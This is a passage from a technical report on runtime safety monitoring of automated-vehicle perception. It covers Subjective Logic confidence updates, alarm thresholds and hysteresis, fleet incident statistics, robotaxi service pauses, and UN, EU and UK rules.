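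Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore require an impact assessment after a trigger. The assessors check the claims above and below the challenged one, whether the problem affects the whole fleet or one region, and whether the trigger was set wrongly. They may then record a rebuttal, for example that another sensor is compensating for the missed pedestrians, or that the conditions were unusual and are unlikely to recur. Such rebuttals can be right, but a team that accepts one after every alarm will end up in practical drift. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends a written justification for each defeater, especially when the team dismisses it, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

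Good performance cannot improve a claim's status under a rule that can only refute the claim or leave it unchanged. After a million clean frames, the claim has the same status as on its first day in service, unless someone reviews it and changes that status.

### Updating a probability

Engineers can express their confidence as a probability, which rises after good results and falls after bad ones. Suppose the hypothetical detector missed 10 of 1,000 independent test frames. If engineers considered all miss rates equally likely before the test, a Beta distribution describes how plausible each rate is afterwards. Its two parameters are the number of misses plus 1 and the number of hits plus 1, here 11 and 991. The probability that the true miss rate is at most 2% is then about 99%.

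Engineers can easily include new results by adding them to the counts, which is called a Beta-binomial update. After 36 misses in 600 frames, the parameters become 47 and 1,555, and the probability that the claim is true falls to 0.7%.

That drop, which leaves the claim almost certainly false, assumes that the frames are independent. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, the 600 frames carry about as much information as 32 independent ones with two misses, and the probability that the claim is true falls only from 99% to 97%.

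The update also assumes a constant miss rate, so, like any cumulative average, it responds little to a recent rise in misses after a long good record. Engineers can avoid this by discarding old data, but then they lose most of the evidence that supported the claim at release.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An estimate of 50% can mean that a detector succeeded in 500 of 1,000 trials, or that nobody has tested it. Subjective Logic, the calculus that CUBICS uses for its separate situations, keeps these two cases apart. Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, explains its basic unit, the opinion. An opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a base rate, which is the probability assumed without any evidence. With r successes and s failures,

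belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

and the rest is uncertainty.

The untested detector has an uncertainty of 1. The detector with 500 successes and 500 failures has a belief and a disbelief of 0.499 each and an uncertainty of 0.002. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, so opinions differ from ordinary probabilities mainly in how engineers combine them.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies this to windowed SPIs. Herd, Heinemann and two colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS studied a function that helps a car through motorway roadworks and depends on a neural network to detect traffic cones. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. These counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008.

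The team then added uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data. An uncertainty of 0.2 corresponds to only eight observations, so raising the uncertainty that far would discard nearly all the evidence from the 2,440 test cones.

In service, the method works in five steps:

1. For each frame, the monitor divides the number of missed cones by the number of cones present within a set distance.
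2. It counts the frame as a violation if the result is at least 0.5, and as a success otherwise.
3. After ten frames, it turns the two counts into an opinion.
4. It fuses this opinion with the existing opinion about the claim.
5. If the window contained violations, it moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief.

A window without violations has a belief of 0.833 (10/12), a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.167. With two violations, belief falls to 0.667 and disbelief rises to 0.167. Uncertainty stays at 0.167 because it depends only on the number of frames.

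### Fusion and refutation

Step 4 uses cumulative fusion. As *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) defines it, two opinions with beliefs b₁ and b₂ and uncertainties u₁ and u₂ combine into

belief = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

uncertainty = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

Two clean windows give a belief of 0.909 and an uncertainty of 0.091, the same values the original formulas give for 20 successes. *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* proves that this match holds in general. Fusion is therefore a Beta-binomial update in another notation, and only step 5 departs from ordinary probability.

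Step 5 uses an operator from an earlier paper, *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). In Herd and Heinemann's verbal description, the operator moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the belief that the indicator is violated, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. The simplest rule that fits this description moves a share of belief equal to the window's disbelief, which is one sixth for a window with two violations. The last row of the table and the later calculations about refutation assume this rule.

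| Opinion about the cone detector | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After testing, without added uncertainty | 0.9558 | 0.0434 | 0.0008 |
| After a clean window | 0.9560 | 0.0432 | 0.0008 |
| After two violations, fusion only | 0.9551 | 0.0440 | 0.0008 |
| After two violations, fusion and refutation | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.0008 |

With fusion alone, two bad frames hardly change belief because they are weighed against 2,440 test cones. With refutation, they lower belief by 0.16, and it takes about 890 clean windows to reverse that drop. The team intended this imbalance because a violation should prompt action, while a clean window is only weak evidence of safety.

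However, refutation does not always bring belief below its starting value. If a claim starts with a belief of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, fusing a window with two violations raises its belief to 0.71, and refutation reduces this only to 0.60. Under the rule assumed here, violations can therefore increase belief whenever the claim starts with little evidence, although Herd and Heinemann state that they cannot.

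The team ran the method in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scene the network missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim dropped, then slowly recovered. The final opinion was more certain than the original but had a lower belief. The method also behaved as intended in three further scenarios. Repeated violations turned uncertainty into disbelief, a drive without violations turned it into belief, and a short drive at night left some uncertainty. These runs show that the update works as designed, but the paper reports no false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how often the update lowers confidence in a detector that meets its claim.

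### Where the cone monitor can mislead

The claim concerns a recall near 96%, but a frame passes unless the detector misses at least half of the cones in it. A detector that misses four of ten cones in every frame has a recall of 60%, yet it never causes a violation, so each window strengthens the claim.

The same limit can also be too strict, depending on how many cones are in view. The next table compares the detector at its tested miss rate of 4.3% with one that misses three times as many cones, assuming that misses are independent.

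| Cones per frame | Frames that fail at the tested miss rate | Windows with a violation at the tested miss rate | Windows with a violation when misses triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 36% | 75% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 59% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 5% |

With one or two cones in view, a detector that performs as it did in testing would be penalised in a third to over half of its windows. With ten cones in view, 95% of windows are clean even after misses triple, and each clean window raises belief as much as one from a detector that has not degraded. Comparing the share of cones missed over the whole window with the claimed recall would avoid both problems, though the windows would have to be much longer than ten frames.

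Frames without cones count as successes, which is a form of the empty-window problem. At ten frames a second, an hour on a motorway without roadworks adds 36,000 successes and raises belief from 0.956 to 0.997, although there were no cones to detect.

Fusing the opinions also adds cones to frames, because the test evidence is counted in cones and the service evidence in frames. The belief of 0.956 is close to the detector's recall, not to the probability that the detector meets a requirement. It would be the same whether the safety case required a recall of 90% or 99%, though the detector almost certainly meets the first requirement and almost certainly fails the second. The Beta distribution for the same counts does give the probability of meeting a requirement. It gives a 93% probability that recall is above 95%, and well under 0.1% that it is above 97%.

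A longer record makes the imbalance between rewards and penalties worse. Each clean window adds less belief than the one before, because it joins a larger body of evidence, while a violation always removes the same share. Suppose one window in 1,000 contains a single bad frame, so that 99.99% of frames pass. Average belief would fall to about 0.63 after 12,000 windows and 0.31 after 36,000, which is ten hours at ten frames a second. Over months of use in a fleet, this rule would erode confidence in a nearly perfect detector. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing uncertainty over time when no fresh evidence arrives. If engineers also discounted old evidence during normal operation, the belief added by each clean window would stop shrinking, and overall belief could recover.

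The method assumes that windows are independent and do not overlap. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) gives non-overlapping periods as an example of where cumulative fusion applies. If engineers fused the result of a ten-frame sliding window after every frame, 100 frames would produce 91 windows and count as 910 frames of evidence. Even non-overlapping windows are not independent when one cause affects several of them. If a lorry hides the same cones for three seconds and each of three windows has two violations, belief drops from 0.956 to about 0.55. The team plans to model the correlation between windows.

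The simulator gives the monitor the position of every cone. On the road, the monitor would need another source for these positions, such as a second sensor. If each frame contained one cone and that source led the monitor to record a false miss in 2% of frames, with independent errors, 18% of windows would contain a violation even if the detector found every cone.

Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the method depends on accurate data and on thresholds that may need extensive tuning, and that it may demand too much computing power for some vehicles. They propose keeping fast and slow indicators in separate subclaims so that the same evidence does not count twice. To prevent hasty reactions, they also suggest a "minimum evidence window", which means acting only if a drop in confidence lasts for a set time or number of observations. This would not filter out a single bad window, because belief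 takes about 890 clean windows to recover. The condition should apply to new violations instead.

### Carrying the result up the argument

A change in one claim also affects the claims it supports. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) calculate this effect in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* by giving every link in the argument its own opinion, which expresses how far the conclusion follows from the evidence below it. If a claim depends on two subclaims both being true, the method multiplies their opinions. If either of two safeguards is enough, it uses the equivalent of a logical "or". If two sources support the same claim, it fuses their opinions.

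In the paper's example, three pieces of evidence support a small argument, and each link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86, because some uncertainty remains at every link. When belief in the three pieces of evidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

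These figures are less precise than they look, because the link opinions in the example were simply chosen. The paper suggests deriving them from data or expert judgement, and acknowledges that a large argument needs many of them. The calculation also assumes that the evidence is independent, which the paper says is often untrue, for instance when several metrics come from the same dataset. The paper says such methods are not widely adopted in practice because they take extra effort and guidance is lacking. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate quantitative confidence measures to give an illusion of rigour.

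Denney and Pai use the result to calculate the risk of an accident rather than confidence in a top claim. Their framework represents the system as a chain of events, from causes such as obscured runway markings, through a hazard such as an aircraft leaving the centreline, to an accident. Each safeguard along the chain has a probability of working.

Exposure links the indicators to this chain. If the highest acceptable probability of running off the side of the runway is one in a million per taxi operation, the matching indicator allows at most one such event in a million operations. If 10% of those operations take place at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility, the indicator for those conditions has an exposure of 100,000 operations. Engineers can set indicators for the safeguards in the same way, such as the limit of two failures in ten operations for the safeguard that disengages the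 neural network.

### The taxiing example in numbers

In the example, this safeguard worked in 24 of the 32 flight tests. Denney and Pai represent these results by a Beta distribution with parameters 24 and 8 and a mean of 0.75. Operators then let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, so that the aircraft spends less time on the runway. In ten operations, the safeguard fails to meet the original requirement four times. Denney and Pai insist on counting failures by that requirement, because counting by the relaxed rule would hide the effect of relaxing it.

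The distribution's parameters become 30 and 12, and its mean drops to 0.714. The paper also updates the probability that the runway markings are obscured. It then assumes that operators relax a second safeguard, emergency braking.

| Quantity | Before service | After ten operations | After braking is relaxed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first safeguard works | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
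| Probability of obscured markings | 5% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| Probability of running off the side | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 | 24 in 100,000 |
| Risk compared with the approved level | 1 | 1.49 | about 15 |

After the first change, the accident probability remains in the "low" category of the risk table, and Denney and Pai say that the change may be acceptably safe. But the risk ratio, which is the current probability divided by the approved one, has risen by 49%. After the second change, the risk exceeds the acceptable level even if no aircraft has left the runway. Plotting the ratio over time can therefore reveal practical drift that does not appear in the risk category or the accident record.

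The 49% figure reflects the obscured markings more than the relaxed safeguard. Most of the extra risk comes from the markings, because the probability that they are obscured rises by a third, while the probability that the safeguard fails rises by only a seventh, from 0.25 to 0.286. The evidence that the safeguard has worsened is also weak, since a safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would fail at least four times in 22% of ten-operation blocks.

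The two updates also contradict each other. The paper counts the six operations without a failure as successes for the safeguard, but assumes the markings were obscured only in the four operations in which it failed. If the safeguard was needed only four times, it failed every time, and the probability that it works drops to 0.667. If it was needed ten times, the markings were obscured in all ten operations, and the probability of obscured markings rises to 9.5%. The risk ratio would then be roughly 1.7 or 2.1, assuming the risk is proportional to both probabilities. Like the cone monitor's empty frames, an operation that doesn't need the safeguard should not count as a success.

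The approved level of 1.6 in 100,000 also does not fit the rest of the example, because it is above the limit of one in 100,000 that Denney and Pai set for these conditions. They present the numbers only as illustrations, and the method does not depend on them. They also acknowledge that their software passes only average values up the chain, not the uncertainty around them, and that the example covers a single set of operating conditions. People may reasonably doubt calculated probabilities for such rare events, and Denney and Pai see the risk ratio as a partial answer because it compares two estimates from the same model.

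### When no indicator gave a warning

Methods that count clean windows as evidence of safety assume that the indicators would have reacted to a real problem. Ratiu and colleagues derived meta-SPIs to test this assumption. They wrote out the argument for relying on SPIs, listed eleven ways it could fail, and proposed eight monitors for those failures. The most important monitor tracks losses that come without warning.

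A loss that occurs without a warning should reduce confidence in every clean record that the same indicators produced. Suppose engineers assumed that their indicators would warn of 95% of coming losses and would rarely give an alarm otherwise. A month without a warning would then divide the odds of a coming loss by 20. If three losses occur without a warning, that assumption is hard to defend, because with an independent 5% chance of missing each loss, the indicators would miss all three only once in 8,000 times. With a base rate of 0.5, Subjective Logic estimates from these three misses and no successes that the indicators warn of 20% of losses. At that rate, a month without a warning divides the odds by only 1.25, so most of the confidence that engineers took from earlier quiet months was unjustified.

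Other meta-SPIs monitor the team that analyses violations. One fires when an indicator is violated again before the team finishes analysing the previous violation, which suggests that the team can't keep up. Another fires when the team finds no conclusive cause, and a third fires when violations continue but the data show neither a change in the system nor a weakness in the indicators.

False alarms can trigger these monitors too. If an indicator gives a false alarm every ten days on average and each analysis takes five days, there is about a 39% chance that another false alarm will arrive before the analysis ends. The team would look overloaded even if nothing were wrong with the vehicles. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated the meta-SPIs, and most still lack the numerical threshold and exposure engineers would need to tell such coincidences from a real weakness.

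## What should follow an alarm, in one vehicle and across a fleet?

When the invented detector's alarm goes off, the cause could be a hazed lens on one vehicle, a new software version that makes every vehicle perform worse, or a bad minute produced by chance. The response has to begin before anyone knows which. Ratiu and colleagues suggest scaling it to the estimated increase in risk, with examples ranging from lowering speeds, to using geofences to keep vehicles out of certain areas, to grounding the fleet. A large fleet has less time to respond than a small one because it covers more kilometres each day.

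| Time available | Typical trigger | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A runtime monitor or a short window in one vehicle | Slow down, keep a longer distance, rely on another sensor, stop |
| Hours or days | A windowed indicator for a vehicle, a city or a type of weather | Clean the camera, suspend driving in rain, close some routes, lower the top speed |
| Weeks | A violation whose cause engineers have found | Label new images, retrain and test the network, revise the safety case |

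### Responses within seconds

Slowing down makes late detections less dangerous. With half a second to react and firm braking, a vehicle at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time if the detector first reports a pedestrian at 15 metres. At 30 km/h it needs only about 9 metres. A lower speed does not help the detector find people it misses, so the vehicle also needs another source of information.

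In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a vehicle that loses its most advanced perception but keeps a simpler core can drive on under restrictions or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) ties similar responses to a camera health score. If the camera is degraded, the vehicle increases its following distance or cross-checks with other sensors. If the camera's condition is critical, the vehicle hands over control or carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The right choice depends on which abilities remain. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that after some faults a vehicle must keep driving in a reduced mode, while after others it only needs to reach a safe state.

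A windowed alarm usually comes too late to prevent the first hazard, so checks on individual frames or control steps have to provide that protection. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested such protection in a simulator by repeating 85 runs in which a monitor had raised an alarm before a collision. When the vehicle instead braked fully from the moment of the alarm, it avoided 82 of the collisions. The paper acknowledges that it has not yet tested equally hard braking at moments without an alarm. Braking at almost any moment may prevent some collisions, so the monitor's contribution is still unknown.

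The windowed alarm limits how much harm follows the first hazard. Suppose a software update raises the miss rate to 6% in 1,000 vehicles, each with one hour of scored operation a day. At the rate assumed earlier, two extra dangerous events per 100,000 hours, the fleet would cause 0.02 extra events a day. The expected total would be 0.02 events if the operator withdraws the update after a day, and 1.2 if nobody notices the problem for 60 days.

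### Restrictions and repairs

In Atlanta, a storm trapped an empty Waymo robotaxi on a flooded street before the National Weather Service had issued any warning. CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities* reports that the company then removed its vehicles from the city's streets and later paused service in Texas because of the forecast. The pause came too late to help the first vehicle, but it kept others away from the same hazard.

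Operators can also restrict one type of road and leave the rest of the service running. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped using freeways in May while it revised its software for construction zones and flooded roads, but continued to drive on city streets. The newspaper's *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its whole San Francisco Bay Area service in November ahead of forecast storms. A narrower option is to set driving rules for a small part of the operational design domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of driving more slowly and carefully on icy roads.

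Engineers need the miss rate for each condition to choose a restriction. If the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in clear weather and 6% in rain, suspending service in rain brings the rate back to 2%. If haze on the lens has raised the miss rate to 6% in all weather, the same restriction reduces exposure but does not fix the lens.

Repairs take longer because engineers have to find the cause, collect examples, retrain the network and test it again. The logs that triggered the alarm can supply some of the examples, as *Connected Dependability Cage* proposes. However, logs of disagreement between sensors contain no cases in which every sensor missed a pedestrian. Engineers who retrain only on these logs may reduce disagreements without improving the network's performance in the cases that the monitor cannot detect.

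Ratiu and colleagues also propose meta-SPIs to monitor the response. One detects further violations of the same indicator after a fix. Another detects violations that continue after the operator has restricted the service, in which case the operator should tighten the restrictions and possibly ground the fleet.

### When stopping creates a hazard

A stopped vehicle is safe only if other road users can avoid it. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A later commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the vehicles lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped where they were under a "minimal risk" policy, and that other vehicles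 rear-ended some of them. If that account is right, a response meant to reduce risk in one vehicle created a hazard when many vehicles carried it out at once.

A response that works well for one vehicle can also overwhelm the people who support the fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic signals. Some asked staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a spike in these requests caused a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. If 20 staff each handle one request a minute and the fleet sends 25, the backlog grows by five a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits more than seven minutes.

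Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may have to clear such a jam in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each vehicle as independent. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports that Waymo told its fleet to pull over, returned the vehicles to depots in waves, and then announced a software update to make them more decisive at unlit traffic lights. Operators therefore need to rehearse simultaneous alarms as well as single ones.

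### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, defined three measures that separate a monitor's benefits from its costs:

- **Safety gain** is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- **Residual hazard** is its safety with perfect perception minus its safety with the monitor.
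- **Availability cost** is how much of its mission the system completes without the monitor minus how much it completes with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. In the simplest version, every error is equally dangerous and every alarm prevents the harm. With n images,

safety gain = errors flagged / n

residual hazard = errors not flagged / n

availability cost = correct outputs flagged / n

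Scoring a monitor image by image can make it look better than it is. In 53 simulated drives, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while faults such as smoke or sun flare disturbed the camera images. The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors in individual images, with an availability cost of 6.5%, but it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a single false alarm could waste most of it. The simulation also let the car stop instantly, which a real car cannot do. Accidents occurred in only about 15% of the runs, so the half that the monitor prevented amounts to about four.

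False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. In another test, Guerin and colleagues monitored a drone that had to choose an emergency landing site. When the monitor wrongly rejected a safe site, the drone sometimes had no other safe choice and opened its parachute wherever it was. With the monitor, 20% of the hazard remained when the researchers scored each candidate site separately, but about two thirds remained when they scored the site the drone chose.

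Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to their runway detector, which made an error on 20.2% of images. Three monitors together reduced the residual hazard to 10.5%, at an availability cost of 31.1%. They rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, only slightly better than the 41% that rejecting as many images at random would catch. Some of the rejections are deliberate, because one monitor rejects images from outside the permitted landing approach even when the detector gets them right. Dario and colleagues nevertheless conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

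### A more sensitive alarm, in numbers

The invented detector shows how the choice of threshold affects all three measures. In this example, it runs on 10,000 separate windows of 100 independent frames each. In 200 of them it has degraded to a miss rate of 6%, and in the rest it is healthy, with a miss rate of 2%. The hazard here is a window in which the vehicle drives with the degraded detector and no alarm.

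| Alarm count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 misses | 50 windows (0.50%) | 150 windows (1.50%) | 9 windows (0.09%) | 15% |
| 5 misses | 145 windows (1.45%) | 55 windows (0.55%) | 498 windows (4.98%) | 77% |

Lowering the alarm count from eight to five cuts the residual hazard by almost two thirds, but each additional correct alarm comes with about five additional false ones. Staff who find three in four alarms false may stop taking them seriously. If they respond to only one alarm in three, they act on about 48 of the 145 correct alarms. With an alarm count of eight, they would have acted on 50 if they had responded to every alarm.

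The better alarm setting also depends on how the vehicle responds. Suppose each correct alarm prevents an hour of driving with the degraded detector, and an emergency stop in traffic causes one dangerous event per 100,000 stops. Over 100,000 repetitions of this example, an alarm set at eight misses would prevent about 100 dangerous events and cause 59. An alarm set at five would prevent about 290 and cause 643, so the more sensitive alarm would make the vehicle less safe.

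If the vehicle only slowed down after five misses, the alarm could prevent more dangerous events than it causes. If slowing causes a tenth as many such events as stopping and prevents half as many as a correct stop, the alarm would prevent about 145 and cause 64. Engineers can therefore use a sensitive threshold for a mild response and a stricter one for stopping.

These results depend on how often the detector degrades and by how much. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) warns that a good monitor with a poor threshold can still leave a system unsafe, and compares ways to set thresholds when future threats are unknown.

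### When to clear the alarm

If an alarm starts and ends at the same threshold, it can switch off by chance during a real fault. Suppose the invented detector's alarm starts at 22 misses in a 500-frame window. At a miss rate of 6%, about 5% of windows contain fewer than 22 misses, and the vehicle would return to normal speed after each of them.

Engineers can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for clearing the alarm than for raising it, which is called hysteresis. If the alarm clears only when a separate window contains 14 misses or fewer, a detector that is still degraded would clear it in fewer than 0.1% of windows. A healthy detector would clear it in about 92%, so a vehicle that has recovered rarely waits more than one or two windows.

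A restriction can also lower the miss rate without fixing the detector. If an operator suspends driving in rain, the detector stops missing people in rain because the vehicles no longer drive in it. The lower miss rate shows that the restriction works, but not that lifting it would be safe. Before lifting it, engineers need results from rain, for example from test drives with a safety driver or from recordings run through the repaired network. A grounded fleet produces no new data from service.

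### Events too rare for one vehicle

Only a whole fleet can drive far enough to test Koopman's budget of one incident per 100 million km. If incidents are independent and their rate is constant, their number follows the Poisson distribution. With m incidents expected, the chance of exactly k is

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

A fleet that exactly meets the budget averages one incident per 100 million km. Over that distance, it has an 8% chance of at least three incidents and a 1.9% chance of at least four. Three incidents are therefore weak evidence that a fleet exceeds the budget, and four are fairly strong evidence, if engineers chose the stretch of 100 million km before they saw the incidents.

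Such a test often misses a real problem. If the true rate is three times the budget, the fleet has only a 58% chance of at least three incidents in that distance and a 35% chance of at least four.

Showing that the fleet meets the budget takes even more driving. If no incidents occur, the fleet must drive far enough that, at the budgeted rate, there would have been a 95% probability of at least one. If m is the expected number of incidents at that rate, this requires e⁻ᵐ = 0.05, so m is about 3 and the distance is about 300 million km. If one incident occurs, the required distance rises to about 474 million km.

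Only the largest fleets have driven that far. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Baidu's vehicles had driven more than 300 million km autonomously by April 2026, including over 190 million without a safety driver. Even if Baidu had no incident of the budgeted type in those 190 million km, a fleet with exactly the budgeted rate would have a 15% chance of the same record. Over the 274 million km (170 million miles) that Waymo reported in May 2026, such a fleet would have a 6.5% chance of no incident.

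### Does the leading indicator predict harm?

Leading indicators give engineers data much sooner, but a fall in near misses reduces risk only if near misses and incidents share causes. Engineers can test this by comparing the indicators with later incidents, as UL 4600 recommends.

Because incidents are rare, their link to near misses is hard to measure. Suppose a fleet records 2,000 near misses and four incidents, or one incident per 500 near misses. The 95% interval for the expected number of incidents runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, so the true ratio could be anywhere from one per 200 to one per 1,800. An engineer who predicted incidents from the observed ratio could be wrong by a factor of several.

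Engineers can use more frequent, less serious events to check whether an indicator predicts harm. They can test whether a high miss rate predicts hard braking, then whether hard braking predicts minor contact, and compare both with the few serious incidents. They have to allow for traffic, because all of these events are more common in a busy city. They should also repeat the test after changes to the system. For example, an update that smooths the detector's output over time may reduce flicker without helping the detector find more people, and the old link between flicker and harm would no longer hold.

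A master's thesis at Delft University of Technology shows how much the reliability of alarms can depend on the choice of indicators. In *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, Selva Kumar (2024) ran two driving programs side by side in a simulator and compared their positions, detected objects and planned paths. He combined the indicators to recognise three hazardous situations: the car follows another too closely, another vehicle follows it too closely, or the programs give different positions for the car. The method found 104 of 119 such situations and gave 16 false alarms. It was least reliable at recognising that the car was following too closely, where 10 of 28 alarms were false, often because it misinterpreted other vehicles' movements at turns and traffic lights.

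These results are promising for finding scenes that engineers should review, and Selva Kumar also built a tool that exports the scenes for replay in a simulator. But the results do not show that the indicators predict harm, because the test compared them with hazardous situations, not collisions. The reference count came from a person who watched the combined output of the two programs, so it would leave out any danger that both programs missed, and in one scene both missed a bicycle.

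The indicators crossed their thresholds 650 times. Ride-comfort scores, which are normally key performance indicators rather than SPIs, accounted for 171 of these violations. Others had a known and fairly harmless cause. One program could not recognise stop signs and kept planning a path while the car waited at a red light, which counted as a disagreement. If a fleet treated every such violation as a safety alarm, people would soon ignore its alarms.

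### Updates, pooling and late reports

Data from before a software update can't be compared with data from after it, so each version has only a short record. If a fleet drives 5 million km a week and receives an update every six weeks, each version covers only 30 million km, a tenth of the incident-free distance needed to support the budget. Even a version with three times the budgeted incident rate has a 41% chance of finishing its six weeks without an incident.

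Engineers should therefore start a new window with each version and justify any use of older data, for example by showing that the update did not affect pedestrian detection. They can also run both versions on the same recordings, or install the new one in some vehicles first and compare them with the others on the same streets in the same weeks, which removes differences in weather and traffic. But a tenth of the fleet covers only 500,000 km in a week. Even at ten times the budgeted rate, the expected number of incidents over that distance would be 0.05, so a week without problems could rule out common faults but not rare, serious ones.

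Pooling data across a fleet can hide a dangerous city as well as a faulty camera. Suppose ten cities each contribute 10 million km, and the fleet has two incidents, both in the same city. At the budgeted rate, the chance of at least two incidents is 26% for the whole fleet, which is unremarkable, but only 0.5% for that city alone. The chance that at least one of the ten cities would look this bad is about 4.6%, so the result justifies an investigation but does not prove that the city is more dangerous. Leading indicators can help because each city, and often each vehicle, produces enough of them for a separate comparison.

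Late reports make the most recent window look safer than it was. Suppose a fleet has 20 near misses a week, of which 40% reach the database in the same week, 80% by the end of the next week and all of them by the end of the third. If the true number stays at 20, the database will show 20, 16 and 8 for the latest three weeks, which looks like an improvement. If the true number doubles to 40 in the latest week, the database will show 16 for that week, which is still below the usual 20.

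Engineers can estimate the true number of near misses by dividing each week's count by the share of reports that usually arrive by then. For the latest week, 16 reports divided by 0.4 gives 40. This correction also magnifies chance variation, since each extra report that week adds 2.5 near misses to the estimate, and it fails if staff fall behind and reports take longer than usual. For rare incidents, engineers can instead leave the last few weeks out of both the incident count and the distance driven. This delays detection, so they still need faster indicators, such as the vehicles' automatic records of missed detections, to monitor those weeks.

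## What do the rules require, and what has monitoring shown in service?

Lawmakers increasingly require manufacturers to monitor automated vehicles in service, but largely let them choose the metric, the window and the threshold. Companies publish little about the indicators they use. The best-documented cases come from US investigations of Waymo's robotaxis and Tesla's driver assistance.

### The UN regulation

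On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules approved the first international regulation on fully driverless systems. The regulation is not yet binding, although Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the approval an adoption. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the regulation to the countries in its 1958 vehicle agreement as Draft Regulation No. 185 and gave them six months to object. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Any country can also decline to apply it, and the United States has never joined the agreement.

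The regulation depends heavily on the safety case. Manufacturers must submit one and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. UN News (2026) adds that they must monitor performance continuously and run an audited safety management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the text relies more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests.

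Two manufacturers could therefore be approved with different limits on the miss rate. An authority can hold each to its own claim but cannot easily compare the two, especially if one counts misses by frame and the other by person.

The drafting group is also writing guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* reports that the group has settled its guidance on SPIs and report templates but is still working on metrics for systems that operate outside their operational design domain. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance supports the regulation without adding obligations, so manufacturers would not have to use any metric it recommends.

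### European and British law

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. A footnote in the original text suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers may justify other metrics. The limit applies to the whole vehicle, so a perception team would still have to work out how many missed pedestrians it allows. The limit is also of little use as an alarm, because 1,000 vehicles each running ten hours a day would take 2.7 years to reach 10 million hours.

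Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, but it sets no error rate or window. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Type-approved cars fall outside most of the Act, including Article 72, because the EU regulates them through vehicle law.

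Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also requires the government to monitor the vehicles' general performance and publish a report each year. The Act does not specify how to measure a careful and competent driver, so regulators still need indicators and thresholds.

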